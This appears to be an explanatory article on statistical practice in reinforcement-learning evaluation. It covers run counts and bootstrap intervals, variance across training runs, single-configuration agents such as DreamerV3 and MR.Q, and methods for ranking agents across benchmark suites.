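The preprint by Hafner and colleagues swaps the mean and median labels in both of its DeepMind Control tables, so anyone citing these figures should recalculate them first. A reader who trusted the labels would report a mean of 871 for DreamerV3 in one table and put DMPO ahead of D4PG on the mean. In the table for the 20 tasks with image inputs, DreamerV3's correct mean is 786 and its median is 861. DrQ-v2, the strongest of the other agents in that table, has a mean of 705 and a median of 770.

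### How many runs are enough

Two runs of the same agent on the same game can end with very different scores, because chance affects the network's starting weights, the agent's exploration and often the game. Training takes a lot of compute, so most Atari 100k papers had used three or five runs per game when Agarwal and colleagues tested whether that was enough.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" reports 100 training runs for each of six agents, including DER, on each of the 26 Atari 100k games. Another 100 runs per game for DER brought the total to 18,200 runs, which took 2,400 to 3,600 GPU days. To simulate the result of an ordinary paper, the study drew, say, five of the 100 runs at random for each game and calculated the median score across games. Repeating the draw 100,000 times showed how much a published median might vary by chance.

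The median score varied a lot, and getting a reasonably certain estimate took 50 to 100 runs per game, well above the 20 or 30 that many researchers assumed were enough. For example, OTR had a higher published median than DER, another retuned version of Rainbow, but a larger experiment suggests that DER may be the better agent.

They also copied the results for SPR and raised every score in the copy by a fixed percentage, which gave them two "agents" with a known difference. Detecting a 25% improvement from the medians took 25 runs, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100. When the two agents were identical, their medians could differ by 20% even with 100 runs each. The interquartile mean needed far fewer runs to detect the same improvement.

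Medians from a few runs also have a bias that doesn't average out. On a scale where human level is 1, SPR's expected median changed by 0.03 between 5 and 100 runs. That is more than a third of SPR's average lead over DrQ(ε), another agent in the study. Between 3 and 100 runs, SPR's expected median changed by 0.05 and its expected interquartile mean by only 0.006.

Since few groups can afford 100 runs, Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting a range that reflects the uncertainty. Their method, the stratified bootstrap, works as follows for an agent with five runs per game:

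1. For each game, draw five scores at random from its five runs, allowing the same run to appear more than once.
2. Calculate the interquartile mean of all the drawn scores.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The method works because it combines the runs from all the games. Its intervals were reliable with about ten runs per game but too narrow with three. For the average score on a single game, even 30 runs were often too few.

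Two agents may differ even if their intervals overlap. A better test is an interval for the difference between their scores. With five runs, the interval for DrQ(ε)'s lead over DER in the median was 0.01 to 0.21, so DrQ(ε) was probably better, though perhaps only slightly. The interval for SPR's difference from the original DrQ was −0.09 to 0.18, so either could be ahead.

Fixing the random seed doesn't remove the problem. Agarwal and colleagues trained DER twice with the same 100 seeds and found little correlation between the two sets of scores, because some operations on graphics processors aren't exactly repeatable. Even a repeatable run would show only how the agent performs with that seed.

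### Published rankings re-analysed

Agarwal and colleagues then applied these methods to existing results on three other suites. On Atari 200M, most of the agents had five runs on each of 55 games. M-IQN, a descendant of DQN, had a higher published median than Rainbow, but their intervals overlapped heavily. C51, another descendant, had a reputation for being much better than DQN, but their intervals overlapped when DQN used the newer Adam optimiser.

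The probability of improvement is the chance that a run of one agent beats a run of another on a randomly chosen game. In a ProcGen comparison of six agents, with ten runs per game on the easy setting, several published improvements had a probability of only 50% to 70%, where 50% means no consistent advantage. UCB-DrAC had only a 40% to 50% chance of beating PLR, an agent it had supposedly improved on. This measure ignores the size of a win, so an agent that is 1% better everywhere gets the same probability as one that is twice as good everywhere.

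The results on DeepMind Control were the weakest. Papers at the time compared agents on six tasks, with budgets of 100,000 and 500,000 steps. Most agents did not reliably rank above the ones they were said to beat. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that many of the reported improvements were due to chance.

Reporting has improved since then, but the number of runs has changed less. In October 2026, Lintunen and Machado gave the mean, median, interquartile mean and optimality gap for their Atari agents, all with 95% intervals, from five runs per game. They could use only four runs of DreamerV3 because some games had only four published runs. The DreamerV3 preprint had one run per game on ProcGen, and the journal version has five.

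Error bars also need checking, because papers define them differently. *Open RL Benchmark* (Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the learning curves in a selection of influential papers. The shaded band around a curve showed one standard deviation in some papers, half a standard deviation in others, and the full range of runs or a 95% interval in the rest. Several papers didn't define the band or didn't include one. Huang and colleagues published the complete records of about 25,000 runs so that researchers can recalculate such figures instead of reading them off a chart.

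An error bar can also show variation between episodes instead of between training runs. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, retrained STORM once and reported a Pong score of 18.7 ± 1.6, compared with the published 11.0. The 1.6 is the standard deviation over 20 games played by one trained copy, so it doesn't measure how much scores would vary if STORM were trained again. The difference from the published score could come from luck in training or, as Lu and colleagues warn, from a different protocol.

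### Differences between runs of the same agent

A confidence interval around an agent's average score shows how precisely researchers know that average. The interval shrinks as they add runs, but the spread of scores across runs doesn't, so a narrow interval isn't evidence that the agent is reliable.

Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this spread by training PPO and SAC on 59 control tasks, 48 of them from DeepMind Control, with 100 runs per task. On Pendulum Swingup, about 30% of the PPO runs failed. A chart of the mean plus or minus one standard deviation did not show this group, because most runs were either clearly good or clearly bad and few were near the mean.

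They therefore recommend measuring the spread between the 5th and 95th percentiles as a share of the possible range of scores. The results for DeepMind Control are below, as percentages of the maximum score. Each run's score is its average over all of training. The spread covers the 21 tasks on which every agent had some success, and the other columns cover all 48.

| Agent | Frames | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Spread |
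|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10 million | 20.6 | 28.9 | 35.1 | 29.3 |
| SAC | 1 million | 22.2 | 26.4 | 32.6 | 19.9 |
| TD-MPC | 500,000 | 33.7 | 39.8 | 43.2 | 12.0 |
| TD-MPC2 | 500,000 | 32.6 | 40.7 | 44.8 | 18.2 |

The budgets differ, but the agents trained on the least experience did best, so unequal budgets don't explain their lead. TD-MPC2 has a slightly higher median than the older TD-MPC, but TD-MPC does better in its worst runs, so someone who can train only once might reasonably prefer it. TD-MPC's spread of 12% is still large compared with the spread of at most 5% for the image classifiers that Tanaka and Mahmood trained for reference.

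These measurements also give a rough idea of how many runs a comparison on one task needs. If two agents have the same standard deviation s, and the true difference between their averages is d, then the difference is about twice its standard error when:

runs per agent ≈ 8 × (s ÷ d)²

PPO's standard deviation averaged 11.2 points out of 100 on those 21 tasks. Detecting a 5-point difference between two agents that vary this much takes about 40 runs of each. For agents as consistent as TD-MPC, with a standard deviation of 4.0, it takes about 5. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. The formula is only a guide, since roughly two-thirds of the score distributions for PPO and SAC did not follow a bell curve. Averaging over many tasks reduces the number of runs needed, because good luck on one task tends to cancel bad luck on another.

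Large differences are much easier to establish. Tanaka and Mahmood also trained DQN and Rainbow 100 times on each of the five Atari-5 games, with sticky actions. Both agents' scores varied considerably, but Rainbow's 5th percentile averaged 49% of the score range, while DQN's 95th percentile averaged 28%. Even a few runs of each would almost certainly have put Rainbow ahead.

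## One agent with one configuration on many suites

Retuning an agent for every suite takes a lot of compute and makes comparisons harder to interpret, as the dispute over Rainbow on Atari 100k showed. Some researchers therefore use one configuration, or set of hyperparameters, on every suite. If the agent still does well, its algorithm may also work on a new problem without retuning.

Running one agent with one configuration on many suites is difficult because specialised agents use very different settings. Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, compare two model-free agents, Rainbow, designed for Atari, and TD3, designed for simulated robots. TD3 has a learning rate 16 times as high as Rainbow's, uses batches three times as large, and updates the network copy that supplies its training targets 40 times as often.

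DreamerV3 uses one configuration for every task but starts each run with an untrained network, so five runs on each of the 57 Atari games produced 285 separate networks. This tests whether one learning procedure can acquire each skill from scratch. Gato, a model from 2022, is a single large network trained on expert demonstrations, which it requires, to test whether one network can perform many tasks.

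### DreamerV3 on eight domains

Hafner and colleagues ran DreamerV3 on all six suites and on the video game Minecraft. They count the two versions of DeepMind Control separately, so they report eight domains, with over 150 tasks. The task lists add up to 191 tasks, or 147 if the Atari games and Control tasks that appear twice are counted once.

The main obstacle is scale. Rewards, returns and measurements can be thousands of times larger in one task than in another, and a learning rate that suits one size may fail with another. DreamerV3 compresses the measurements it receives with a function called symlog:

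symlog(x) = sign of x × ln(|x| + 1)

This turns 1 into 0.7 and 10,000 into 9.2. The network predicts rewards and returns by assigning probabilities to a fixed list of values spaced increasingly far apart, so the size of each correction to the network no longer depends on the size of the reward.

To encourage exploration, DreamerV3 gets a small bonus for keeping its choices random. The same bonus could outweigh the returns in one game and be negligible in another, so the algorithm also rescales returns. It divides them by S, the difference between their 5th and 95th percentiles, but only when S is above 1. In a task with almost no rewards, S would be tiny, and dividing by it would magnify noise.

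Hafner and colleagues removed these and other techniques one at a time on 14 tasks. Each was critical on some tasks and made little difference on others, as one would expect if different suites cause different problems.

The results below come from the preprint. The last column gives the strongest specialised agent in each comparison, leaving out agents with more than ten times DreamerV3's experience.

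| Domain | Measure | DreamerV3 | PPO | Specialised agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari 200M | Median, human-normalised | 830% | 180% | MuZero, 693% |
| Atari 100k | Mean, human-normalised | 125% | 11% | EfficientZero, 190% |
| ProcGen | Mean, normalised | 66.0% | 42.8% | PPG, 64.9% |
| DMLab | Mean, human-normalised and capped | 71.4% | 35.9% | IMPALA, 66.3% with ten times the frames |
| DeepMind Control, measurements | Mean out of 1,000 | 754 | 215 | D4PG, 733 |
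| DeepMind Control, images | Mean out of 1,000 | 786 | 206 | DrQ-v2, 705 |
| BSuite | Mean of the categories | 0.63 | 0.47 | Bootstrapped DQN, 0.57 |
| Minecraft | Return | 9.1 | 5.1 | IMPALA, 7.1 |

DreamerV3 has the best score everywhere except on Atari 100k, where EfficientZero had a more favourable protocol.

### What stayed the same and what changed

The learning rate was 0.00004 on every suite. The discount factor, the batch size, the length of the predicted sequences, the size of the exploration bonus and the loss weights, which determine how much each training objective counts, also stayed the same. Researchers commonly have to tune these settings.

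Three other settings varied. In the table, the last column follows from the replay ratio, since each batch contains 1,024 time steps.

| Domain | Replay ratio | Network parameters | Parallel copies of the task | Agent steps per gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft | 32 | 200 million | 64 | 32 |
| Atari 200M, DMLab | 32 | 200 million | 16 | 32 |
| ProcGen | 64 | 200 million | 16 | 16 |
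| Atari 100k | 128 | 200 million | 1 | 8 |
| DeepMind Control, both versions | 512 | 12 million | 16 | 2 |
| BSuite | 1,024 | 200 million | 1 | 1 |

Hafner and colleagues chose the replay ratio to fit each suite's frame budget, balancing computing time against sample efficiency. They used the small network on DeepMind Control because it scored as well as the large one and trained much faster. The number of parallel environment copies had made little difference in earlier experiments, so they based it mostly on the available processors. Minecraft got more copies because it runs slowly, while BSuite's rules require a single one.

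The replay ratio is the most important exception. It plays the same role as the update period, whose best value changed with the frame budget in the study by Obando-Ceron and colleagues. DreamerV3, however, improved as the ratio rose, at least on the two tasks that Hafner and colleagues tested. If this pattern holds elsewhere, the low ratios on large suites serve to save compute, and users can choose the highest ratio their compute allows without searching for the best one. An Atari 200M run took 7.7 GPU days at a ratio of 32, so it might take about 250 GPU days at BSuite's ratio.

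"Fixed hyperparameters" therefore fairly describes how DreamerV3 learns, but not the amount of training or the model size, which someone with a new problem would still have to choose.

### How fair the comparisons were

The specialised agents differ from suite to suite. MuZero appears only on Atari, PPG only on ProcGen and D4PG only on DeepMind Control. This makes the test demanding for DreamerV3, which is compared with a different strong agent on each suite. But it provides no evidence that the specialised agents would fail on the other suites, because nobody ran them there.

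Only PPO appears on all eight domains. Hafner and colleagues used a well-regarded implementation, tuned its learning rate, batch size and exploration bonus to work well across domains, and then kept one configuration. This was not a weak version of PPO, since it averaged 42.8% on ProcGen, slightly above the 41.2% of a version that PPO's designers had tuned for that suite.

This PPO configuration was badly suited to the small budgets, however. It collects 16,384 agent steps (64 sequences of 256 time steps) before each round of training, so an Atari 100k run allows only six rounds. With three passes over each batch, split into eight parts, PPO takes about 150 gradient steps, while DreamerV3 takes 12,500. DreamerV3's replay ratio rose when experience was scarce, but PPO still made only three passes. PPO's 11% on Atari 100k is therefore weak evidence of what it could do there with smaller batches.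 The large budgets are a better test, since PPO gets about 3,000 rounds on Atari 200M, and DreamerV3 still won clearly.

DreamerV3's lead over specialised agents is weakest on ProcGen. It beat PPG on nine of the 16 games and lost on seven, with one run per game, so its 1.1-point lead is best read as a tie. Hafner and colleagues write that DreamerV3 "matches" PPG. DreamerV3 also lost to the fixed PPO on four games (BigFish, FruitBot, Maze and Miner).

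### MR.Q, a general agent without planning

Fujimoto and colleagues suspected that the most useful part of a learned model might be the description of the world an agent acquires while learning to predict. Their agent, MR.Q, turns each situation, and each combination of a situation and an action, into a list of 512 numbers. It learns these lists by predicting the reward, the next situation's list and whether the episode will end, up to five steps ahead. Ordinary model-free learning then uses the lists as input. MR.Q never plans ahead or practises on predicted experience, so it takes much less computation to run than DreamerV3.

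The experiment covered 118 environments with ten runs each: five walking and running tasks from Gym, 28 DeepMind Control tasks in both versions, and 57 Atari games. MR.Q used one set of hyperparameters throughout, and only the first part of the network changed, to accept either images or measurements. It also took one gradient step per agent step in every environment, whereas DreamerV3 varied this ratio. A fixed ratio was easier to keep here because the budgets ranged only from 500,000 to 2.5 million agent steps, compared with 100,000 to 100 million for DreamerV3.

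Gym scores have no common maximum, so Fujimoto and colleagues rescaled them so that random play scores 0 and TD3 scores 1. The table gives the mean scores.

| Agent | Gym | Control, measurements | Control, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | 1.46 | 835 | 602 |
| TD-MPC2 | 1.04 | 783 | 492 |
| DreamerV3 | 0.76 | 530 | 463 |
| PPO | 0.45 | 254 | 110 |
| TD7 | 1.57 | 566 | – |
| DrQ-v2 | – | – | 510 |

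MR.Q led on both versions of DeepMind Control. On Gym it came second to TD7, a successor to TD3. TD7 was far behind on DeepMind Control, even though both suites use the same physics simulator. On Atari, with 10 million frames per game, DreamerV3 came first, using a network about 40 times as large as MR.Q's. MR.Q beat PPO, DQN and Rainbow there.

Changes to MR.Q's design also had different effects on different suites. The agent normally predicts rewards as probabilities over a list of values, much as DreamerV3 does. Predicting a single number instead raised the Gym score by 0.10, although the gain might be due to chance, and lowered the mean human-normalised score on Atari by 0.79. A team that tested only on Gym could easily have chosen the simpler version without noticing the drop on Atari.

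Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge that MR.Q can't handle hard exploration or tasks where the current observation leaves out important information. They didn't run DMLab or BSuite's memory tests, where the second limitation would matter. Their results show that MR.Q works with different kinds of input and action, but on tasks that require a narrower range of abilities than DreamerV3's eight domains.

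### Agents from 2026

*NASDAQ* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method similar to MR.Q that predicts the next observation itself. Earlier agents of this kind struggled with complicated bodies, which Liu and colleagues traced to differences in scale between measurements. If one measurement varies by hundreds and another by hundredths, the first dominates the prediction error and the agent neglects the second. NASDAQ therefore rescales each measurement using its recent average and spread, and leaves out episodes with unusually low returns.

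They tested it on 87 environments, with five runs each. These are mean scores, with the interquartile mean added for Atari 100k:

| Agent | Gym | Control, measurements | Control, images | Atari 100k, mean | Atari 100k, interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASDAQ | 1.79 | 805 | 606 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| MR.Q | 1.50 | 791 | 598 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| DreamerV3 | 0.66 | 530 | 463 | 1.25 | 0.54 |

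The Gym column isn't comparable with the earlier one, because Liu and colleagues used newer versions of the tasks and a larger TD3 as the reference. TD-MPC2 scored 1.04 under the old setup and 0.36 under the new one.

NASDAQ is one method with several configurations. The loss weight for predicting observations is 10 on Gym, 2 on Control from measurements, 0.1 on Control from images and 1 on Atari 100k. A second training objective, predicting the rewards of the next few steps, is used only with images. The agent also trains twice as much per step on Atari 100k and uses a different type of network unit on two Control tasks. Liu and colleagues write that they did not find universal loss weights.

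NASDAQ's own tests suggest how much a stricter rule would lower its scores. With the second objective on everywhere, NASDAQ would score 762 on Control from measurements, below MR.Q's 791. With that objective off everywhere, NASDAQ would score 589 on Control from images and 0.86 on Atari 100k, again below MR.Q. Either way, NASDAQ would lose part of its lead, even if the other weight could still vary.

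Optimistic DreamerV3, by Mete and colleagues, uses one configuration on Atari 100k and the two versions of DeepMind Control, including the same values for the two hyperparameters it adds to DreamerV3. These control how strongly the learned model is biased towards rewarding outcomes and how varied its predictions stay. The agent performed about as well as DreamerV3 on most Control tasks and better on some where rewards are rare. Its mean on Atari 100k was 153%, compared with 97% for DreamerV3 in the same study.

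Nearly all of that 55-point gain comes from two games, Krull (about 31 points) and Up N Down (about 23). In Krull, a few exceptional results raised Optimistic DreamerV3's mean score to 16,816, but its interquartile mean was 7,213, lower than DreamerV3's 8,737. Optimistic DreamerV3 had the higher mean score on 14 games, the lower on 11, and tied on one. The experiment is good evidence that the added objective does little harm with one configuration, and weaker evidence that it helps on a typical game.

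A more modest kind of generality is for the same program to run on many suites. *Jaxnasium* (Ponse, Plaat and Moerland, October 2026) presents a software library in which one small version of PPO, with default hyperparameters, can train on more than 300 environments from 11 suites. The program builds a suitable network from a description of each task's observations and actions. Ponse and colleagues found the library at least as fast as programs written for one type of environment. The library makes experiments across suites much easier to run, but a program that can train on a task may not learn it well.

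### What a fixed configuration establishes

When one configuration does well on several suites, separate tuning for each suite can't explain the scores. But Hafner and colleagues evidently used results from several domains to choose their design, because they mention other ways of balancing reward and exploration for which they found no stable settings across domains. The scores therefore show that one good configuration exists for these suites, but not that it would work on a new problem. The best evidence for that comes from tasks that played little part in the choice.

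In the DreamerV3 experiment, Minecraft comes closest to testing whether one configuration works without being tuned for the task. A run took nine days, too long for extensive tuning, so Hafner and colleagues used their default settings. The agent earned a point for each of 12 items on the way to a diamond, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes to find. All ten DreamerV3 runs found at least one diamond within 100 million frames. No run of PPO, IMPALA or Rainbow did, although Hafner and colleagues had tuned IMPALA and Rainbow for the game. At the end of training, DreamerV3 still found a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes. The team had also simplified the controls, for example by holding the jump key down long enough for a jump to work.

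DeepMind Control provides another test, because Fujimoto and colleagues included ten tasks that are missing from the DreamerV3 preprint's list of 18. Splitting their results for agents that work from measurements gives these averages:

| Agent | The 18 tasks | The ten added tasks | All 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | 869 | 776 | 835 |
| TD-MPC2 | 895 | 582 | 783 |
| DreamerV3 | 758 | 120 | 530 |

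DreamerV3's configuration transferred to some new bodies but not others. The agent learned almost nothing on the seven added tasks with a dog or humanoid body, but it had the best score of any agent on the added task with a swimming fish. Of the other two agents, TD-MPC2 is ahead on the 18 tasks, and MR.Q's overall lead depends on the four dog tasks.

An agent that needs no retuning should also give other researchers roughly the scores that its designers reported. In three cases it's possible to check this on the same tasks with the same number of frames:

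| Agent and suite | Designers' result | Another team's result |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, Control from images, 20 tasks | 786 | 639 |
| DreamerV3, Atari 100k | 125% | 97% |
| MR.Q, Control from measurements, 28 tasks | 835 | 791 |

All three results are 5% to 22% lower. Different versions of the code or small changes in protocol could be responsible, and Liu and colleagues also adjusted the width of MR.Q's network to match its size to the other agents'. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because on the Dog Run task MR.Q scored 569 in its designers' experiment and 300 in the later one, with 95% intervals that are far apart.

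Differences of this size can exceed the leads that these papers report. On the 20 Control tasks with images, MR.Q averages 817, which is 178 points above the DreamerV3 result from the same study but only 31 above the result that DreamerV3's designers published. On Control from measurements, NASDAQ scores 805, which is 14 points above the MR.Q result in the NASDAQ paper but 30 below the original MR.Q result.

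## Whether results on many suites support one ranking of agents

Someone with a new problem, and the computing time to try only one or two agents on it, would like a single ranking from best to worst. Results on many suites seem to offer one: combine each agent's scores into a total and sort the totals. But the step from a higher total to "this agent is better in general" has five premises:

1. The same agents ran on every suite.
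2. Their scores share a scale.
3. There is a good reason for the weight that each suite gets in the total.
4. The differences between agents are larger than the effects of chance and tuning.
5. The tasks are a fair sample of whatever the ranking is supposed to be about.

### Few agents ran on every suite

The tables that Hafner and colleagues published with DreamerV3 contain scores for 19 agents besides DreamerV3 and PPO. None of the 19 has scores on more than one of the six suites. Only IMPALA has scores in two domains, and one of those is Minecraft, which is a single game and so doesn't count as a suite.

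Those 19 agents form 171 pairs. Only 21 pairs have scores in the same domain, and 10 of these come from Atari 100k. The tables contain no direct comparison for the other 150 pairs.

Comparing two agents with DreamerV3 on different suites doesn't show which of the two is better. MuZero's median on Atari 200M is 83% of DreamerV3's, and PPG's mean on ProcGen is 98% of DreamerV3's, but PPG isn't necessarily better than MuZero. DreamerV3 may be weaker on ProcGen, and a percentage of a median on one suite has no fixed relation to a percentage of a mean on another.

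Researchers usually run a specialised agent on suites where they expect it to do well, so its missing scores would probably be lower than its reported ones. For example, TD7, the best agent on Gym, fell far behind on DeepMind Control when Fujimoto and colleagues ran it there.

### Scores that share a scale

An average score across suites depends on the units, because a score of 1 means something different on each suite. On Atari it matches the level of a games tester, and on Gym it matches the level of the TD3 agent. On DeepMind Control it is the highest possible reward, once the scores are divided by 1,000. On BSuite it usually means perfect play from the first episode.

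MR.Q, DreamerV3 and PPO all have scores on the four benchmarks that Fujimoto and colleagues used: Gym, Atari and the two versions of DeepMind Control. MR.Q beats DreamerV3 on every benchmark except Atari, and PPO is always last. The average ranks are 1.25 for MR.Q, 1.75 for DreamerV3 and 3 for PPO. Averaging the four mean scores instead puts DreamerV3 first, by 1.37 to 1.36, because its lead on Atari (3.74 to 2.54) is slightly larger than MR.Q's three leads added together.

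Dividing the Control scores by 500 instead of 1,000, so that 1 stands for half the maximum reward, gives MR.Q a lead of 1.72 to 1.62 from the same results.

Ranks avoid this problem because they use only the order of the agents on each benchmark. But they ignore how far apart the scores are, and they depend on which other agents are compared. If someone added three slightly weaker copies of DreamerV3, all three would rank between DreamerV3 and MR.Q on Atari, and below both on the other benchmarks. MR.Q's rank on Atari would drop from 2 to 5, and its average rank from 1.25 to 2. DreamerV3's average rank would stay at 1.75, which would now be the best.

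### Choosing the weights

Fujimoto and colleagues' 118 environments can count equally, or the four benchmarks can. These are the interquartile means under both schemes, with Control scores divided by 1,000:

| Benchmark | Environments | Weight by environment | Weight by benchmark | MR.Q | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 5 | 4% | 25% | 1.50 | 0.72 |
| Control, measurements | 28 | 24% | 25% | 0.91 | 0.58 |
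| Control, images | 28 | 24% | 25% | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Atari | 57 | 48% | 25% | 0.90 | 1.46 |
| **Average, weighted by environment** | | | | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| **Average, weighted by benchmark** | | | | 1.00 | 0.80 |

DreamerV3 wins under the first scheme and MR.Q under the second. If the other three benchmarks share the remaining weight equally, the lead changes hands when Atari's weight reaches about 45%. (The list of reference scores marks two Atari games as unused, so the Atari average may cover only 55 games, but this reverses neither result.)

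Both schemes have odd consequences. Weighting by environment gives Atari almost half of the total because it had a large catalogue of games. Under weighting by benchmark, one Gym robot task counts as much as 11 Atari games.

Pooling tasks from the six suites raises the same difficulty, because nobody chose each suite's share of the tasks to reflect how much the suite matters. With the task counts that Hafner and colleagues used, the two Atari suites supply 83 of 190 tasks, or 44%, while ProcGen supplies 8%. If each of BSuite's 468 configurations counted as a task, BSuite would make up 74% of the total.

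Different purposes can justify different weights. A team that builds walking robots, for example, has good reason to give Atari no weight. A general ranking has no such purpose to justify its weights, which is why Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, warn that an agent may come first only because the weights happened to suit it.

Another method chooses task weights without assuming a particular purpose for the evaluation. It treats evaluation as a game between two players, one of whom picks agents to get a high score while the other picks tasks to keep the score low. The weights come from the task player's best strategy. This is meant to prevent an agent from winning merely because someone chose favourable weights.

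The results can be strange. With the interquartile means in the table, the task player puts all the weight on Control from images, where MR.Q has its own lowest score but no other agent does better. MR.Q wins by 0.69 to 0.45, and the other 90 environments get no weight. The method also still needs a common scale, because which score is lowest depends on the units.

### Majority votes that go in a circle

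Another approach treats each suite as a voter that ranks the agents. One agent then beats another if it scores higher on most of the suites. This needs no common scale, and copies of DreamerV3 would not affect the comparison between DreamerV3 and MR.Q. But the votes may not produce a ranking at all, as these invented scores show:

| Agent | Suite 1 | Suite 2 | Suite 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
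| A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 |

A beats B on suites 1 and 3, B beats C on suites 1 and 2, and C beats A on suites 2 and 3. Whichever agent is ranked first, another beats it on two of the three suites. All three agents also have the same average rank, 2. A has the highest mean score, but the mean depends on the size of the margins, and comparing margins across suites again requires a common scale.

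Circles also occur in real results. In three BSuite categories (credit assignment, generalisation and noise), PPO beats DQN, DQN beats Bootstrapped DQN, and Bootstrapped DQN beats PPO, each time by two categories to one. This choice of categories is selective. The results over all seven don't quite form a circle, but they don't give a clean ranking either, since, leaving out ties, DQN beats Bootstrapped DQN by 4 to 2, Bootstrapped DQN beats PPO by 4 to 2, and PPO and DQN draw 3 to 3.

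A vote does not reflect the size of a lead. On the same scores, Bootstrapped DQN has a higher average than DQN but loses the vote. Its large lead in exploration counts for one vote, and so does DQN's lead of 0.01 in basic competence.

Voting theory offers several ways to deal with circles, and researchers had already applied some of them to agents before 2026. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) review this work in *Active Evaluation of General Agents*. In one earlier method, Voting-as-Evaluation, each Atari game is a voter whose ballot lists the agents in order of their average scores. A voting rule then combines the 57 ballots:

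- Copeland's rule counts how many other agents each agent beats in a majority vote.
- Ranked pairs accepts the largest majorities first and skips any that would complete a circle.
- Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that disagrees with the ballots on the fewest pairs of agents.

In the example with A, B and C, each agent beats one other, so Copeland's rule produces a three-way tie. The other two rules need a tie-break because all three majorities are the same size.

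The Elo system, which comes from chess, gives each player a rating and predicts the chance that player i beats player j:

chance that i beats j = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of j − rating of i) ÷ 400))

In the Elo system, a lead of 200 points means a 76% chance of winning. Elo gives each player only one rating, so it can't represent a cycle like the one among A, B and C, where each agent beats one rival on two suites out of three and loses to the other on two out of three. It would give all three equal ratings and predict even contests.

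### Active evaluation

These rules normally start from a complete table of scores. Lanctot and colleagues ask how to reach a good ranking with as little testing as possible, a problem they call active evaluation. In each round, a method chooses one task and two agents, receives a score for each agent, and updates its ranking. They judge a method by how quickly its ranking approaches the correct one.

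They measure a ranking's error with a formula that can concentrate on the top k of m agents:

error = α × (share of the true top k that is missing from the method's top k) + (1 − α) × (share of pairs within the true top k that are in the wrong order)

where α = (m − k) ÷ (m − 1). With eight agents and k = 3, α is 5/7, so finding the best three matters more than ordering them. The final figure averages this error over 10,000 rounds.

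The researchers first generated artificial results for 8 agents on 50 tasks, starting from a known correct ranking and letting each task's order deviate from it at random. They then simulated tests on Atari by drawing scores at random around the published averages for eight players, including a human and a random player, on 57 games. These are the errors for k = 3, where lower is better:

| Method | Artificial results | Atari |
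|---|---|---|
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.012 | 0.019 |
| Ranked pairs | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| Elo | 0.009 | 0.033 |
| Copeland's rule | 0.018 | 0.037 |
| Plain averaging | 0.003 | 0.242 |

Soft Condorcet Optimization gives each agent a rating, as Elo does, and adjusts the ratings to reduce the number of pairs on which the ranking conflicts with the votes. If one agent beats each of the others in a majority vote, the optimal ratings rank it first.

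Plain averaging tied for the best result on the artificial data and came last on Atari. An error of 0.242 is roughly what a method would get if one of its top three agents were wrong every time. Lanctot and colleagues take this as a warning about adding up scores from different tasks. Nash averaging, a version of the game between agents and tasks, did badly in both tests because it concentrated on tasks with unusual rankings.

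Nobody knows the correct ranking of Atari agents, however, so Lanctot and colleagues used the ranking that Kemeny's rule gives for the 57 games as the reference in their Atari test. This favours methods that count votes over methods that add up scores. Plain averaging may have produced a different ranking because it measures something different. The test shows that Soft Condorcet Optimization quickly finds the consensus of the games, but cannot show whether agents should be ranked by consensus.

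Nor is the consensus very strong. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. The two tracks of the 2020 ProcGen competition ranked 27 of 45 pairs of teams in the same order, which gives a tau of 0.2. In the Atari data, 15 of the 57 games rank at least 8 of the 28 pairs of players in the opposite order from the consensus, so each of those games has a tau of 0.43 or lower with the consensus.

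Active evaluation also reduces only the compute needed to test already trained agents. On most of these suites, training takes more compute than testing. If every score had to come from a newly trained agent, 10,000 rounds would require 20,000 training runs.

### Differences larger than chance and tuning

When agents' total scores are close, it takes many runs to tell which agent is better. Jordan and colleagues tested eight standard algorithms on 14 small, classic environments, which run fast enough that they could run each algorithm about 334,000 times on each environment. They treated these results as the truth, drew smaller samples from them, and checked how often an ordinary evaluation would have been wrong.

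They conclude that researchers shouldn't trust bootstrap confidence intervals for a general benchmark with fewer than 100 runs per environment. If the task weights come from a game between agents and tasks, identifying the best algorithm could take 1,000 or more runs per environment, unless one algorithm leads everywhere. Researchers also have to estimate these weights, which adds uncertainty. With 100 runs, the average interval was 0.183 wide using these weights, compared with 0.150 using equal weights.

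These figures are higher than the roughly ten runs per game that Agarwal and colleagues found sufficient for the interquartile mean on Atari 100k. Jordan and colleagues had fewer environments to average over, and they used the ordinary mean so that an algorithm's worst environments would count. In their tests, adding environments reduced the uncertainty. Even the smaller number of runs is impractical for some suites. One hundred runs of DreamerV3 on each game of Atari 200M would take about 44,000 GPU days, or 120 years on one GPU.

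More runs can't correct for poor tuning. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of both in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*. They studied algorithms that learn from fixed datasets of recorded behavior by a person, a script or another agent, and that never act in the environment while learning. They tuned ten algorithms on up to 114 datasets, with about 200 hyperparameter settings for most combinations of algorithm and dataset. The experiments took nearly a million GPU-hours.

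Scores varied more between settings than between repeated runs of one setting in 92% of algorithm-dataset combinations. Tuning also changed the order of algorithms. BCQ was ahead of IQL on 49 shared datasets with the published settings, but IQL was ahead after tuning.

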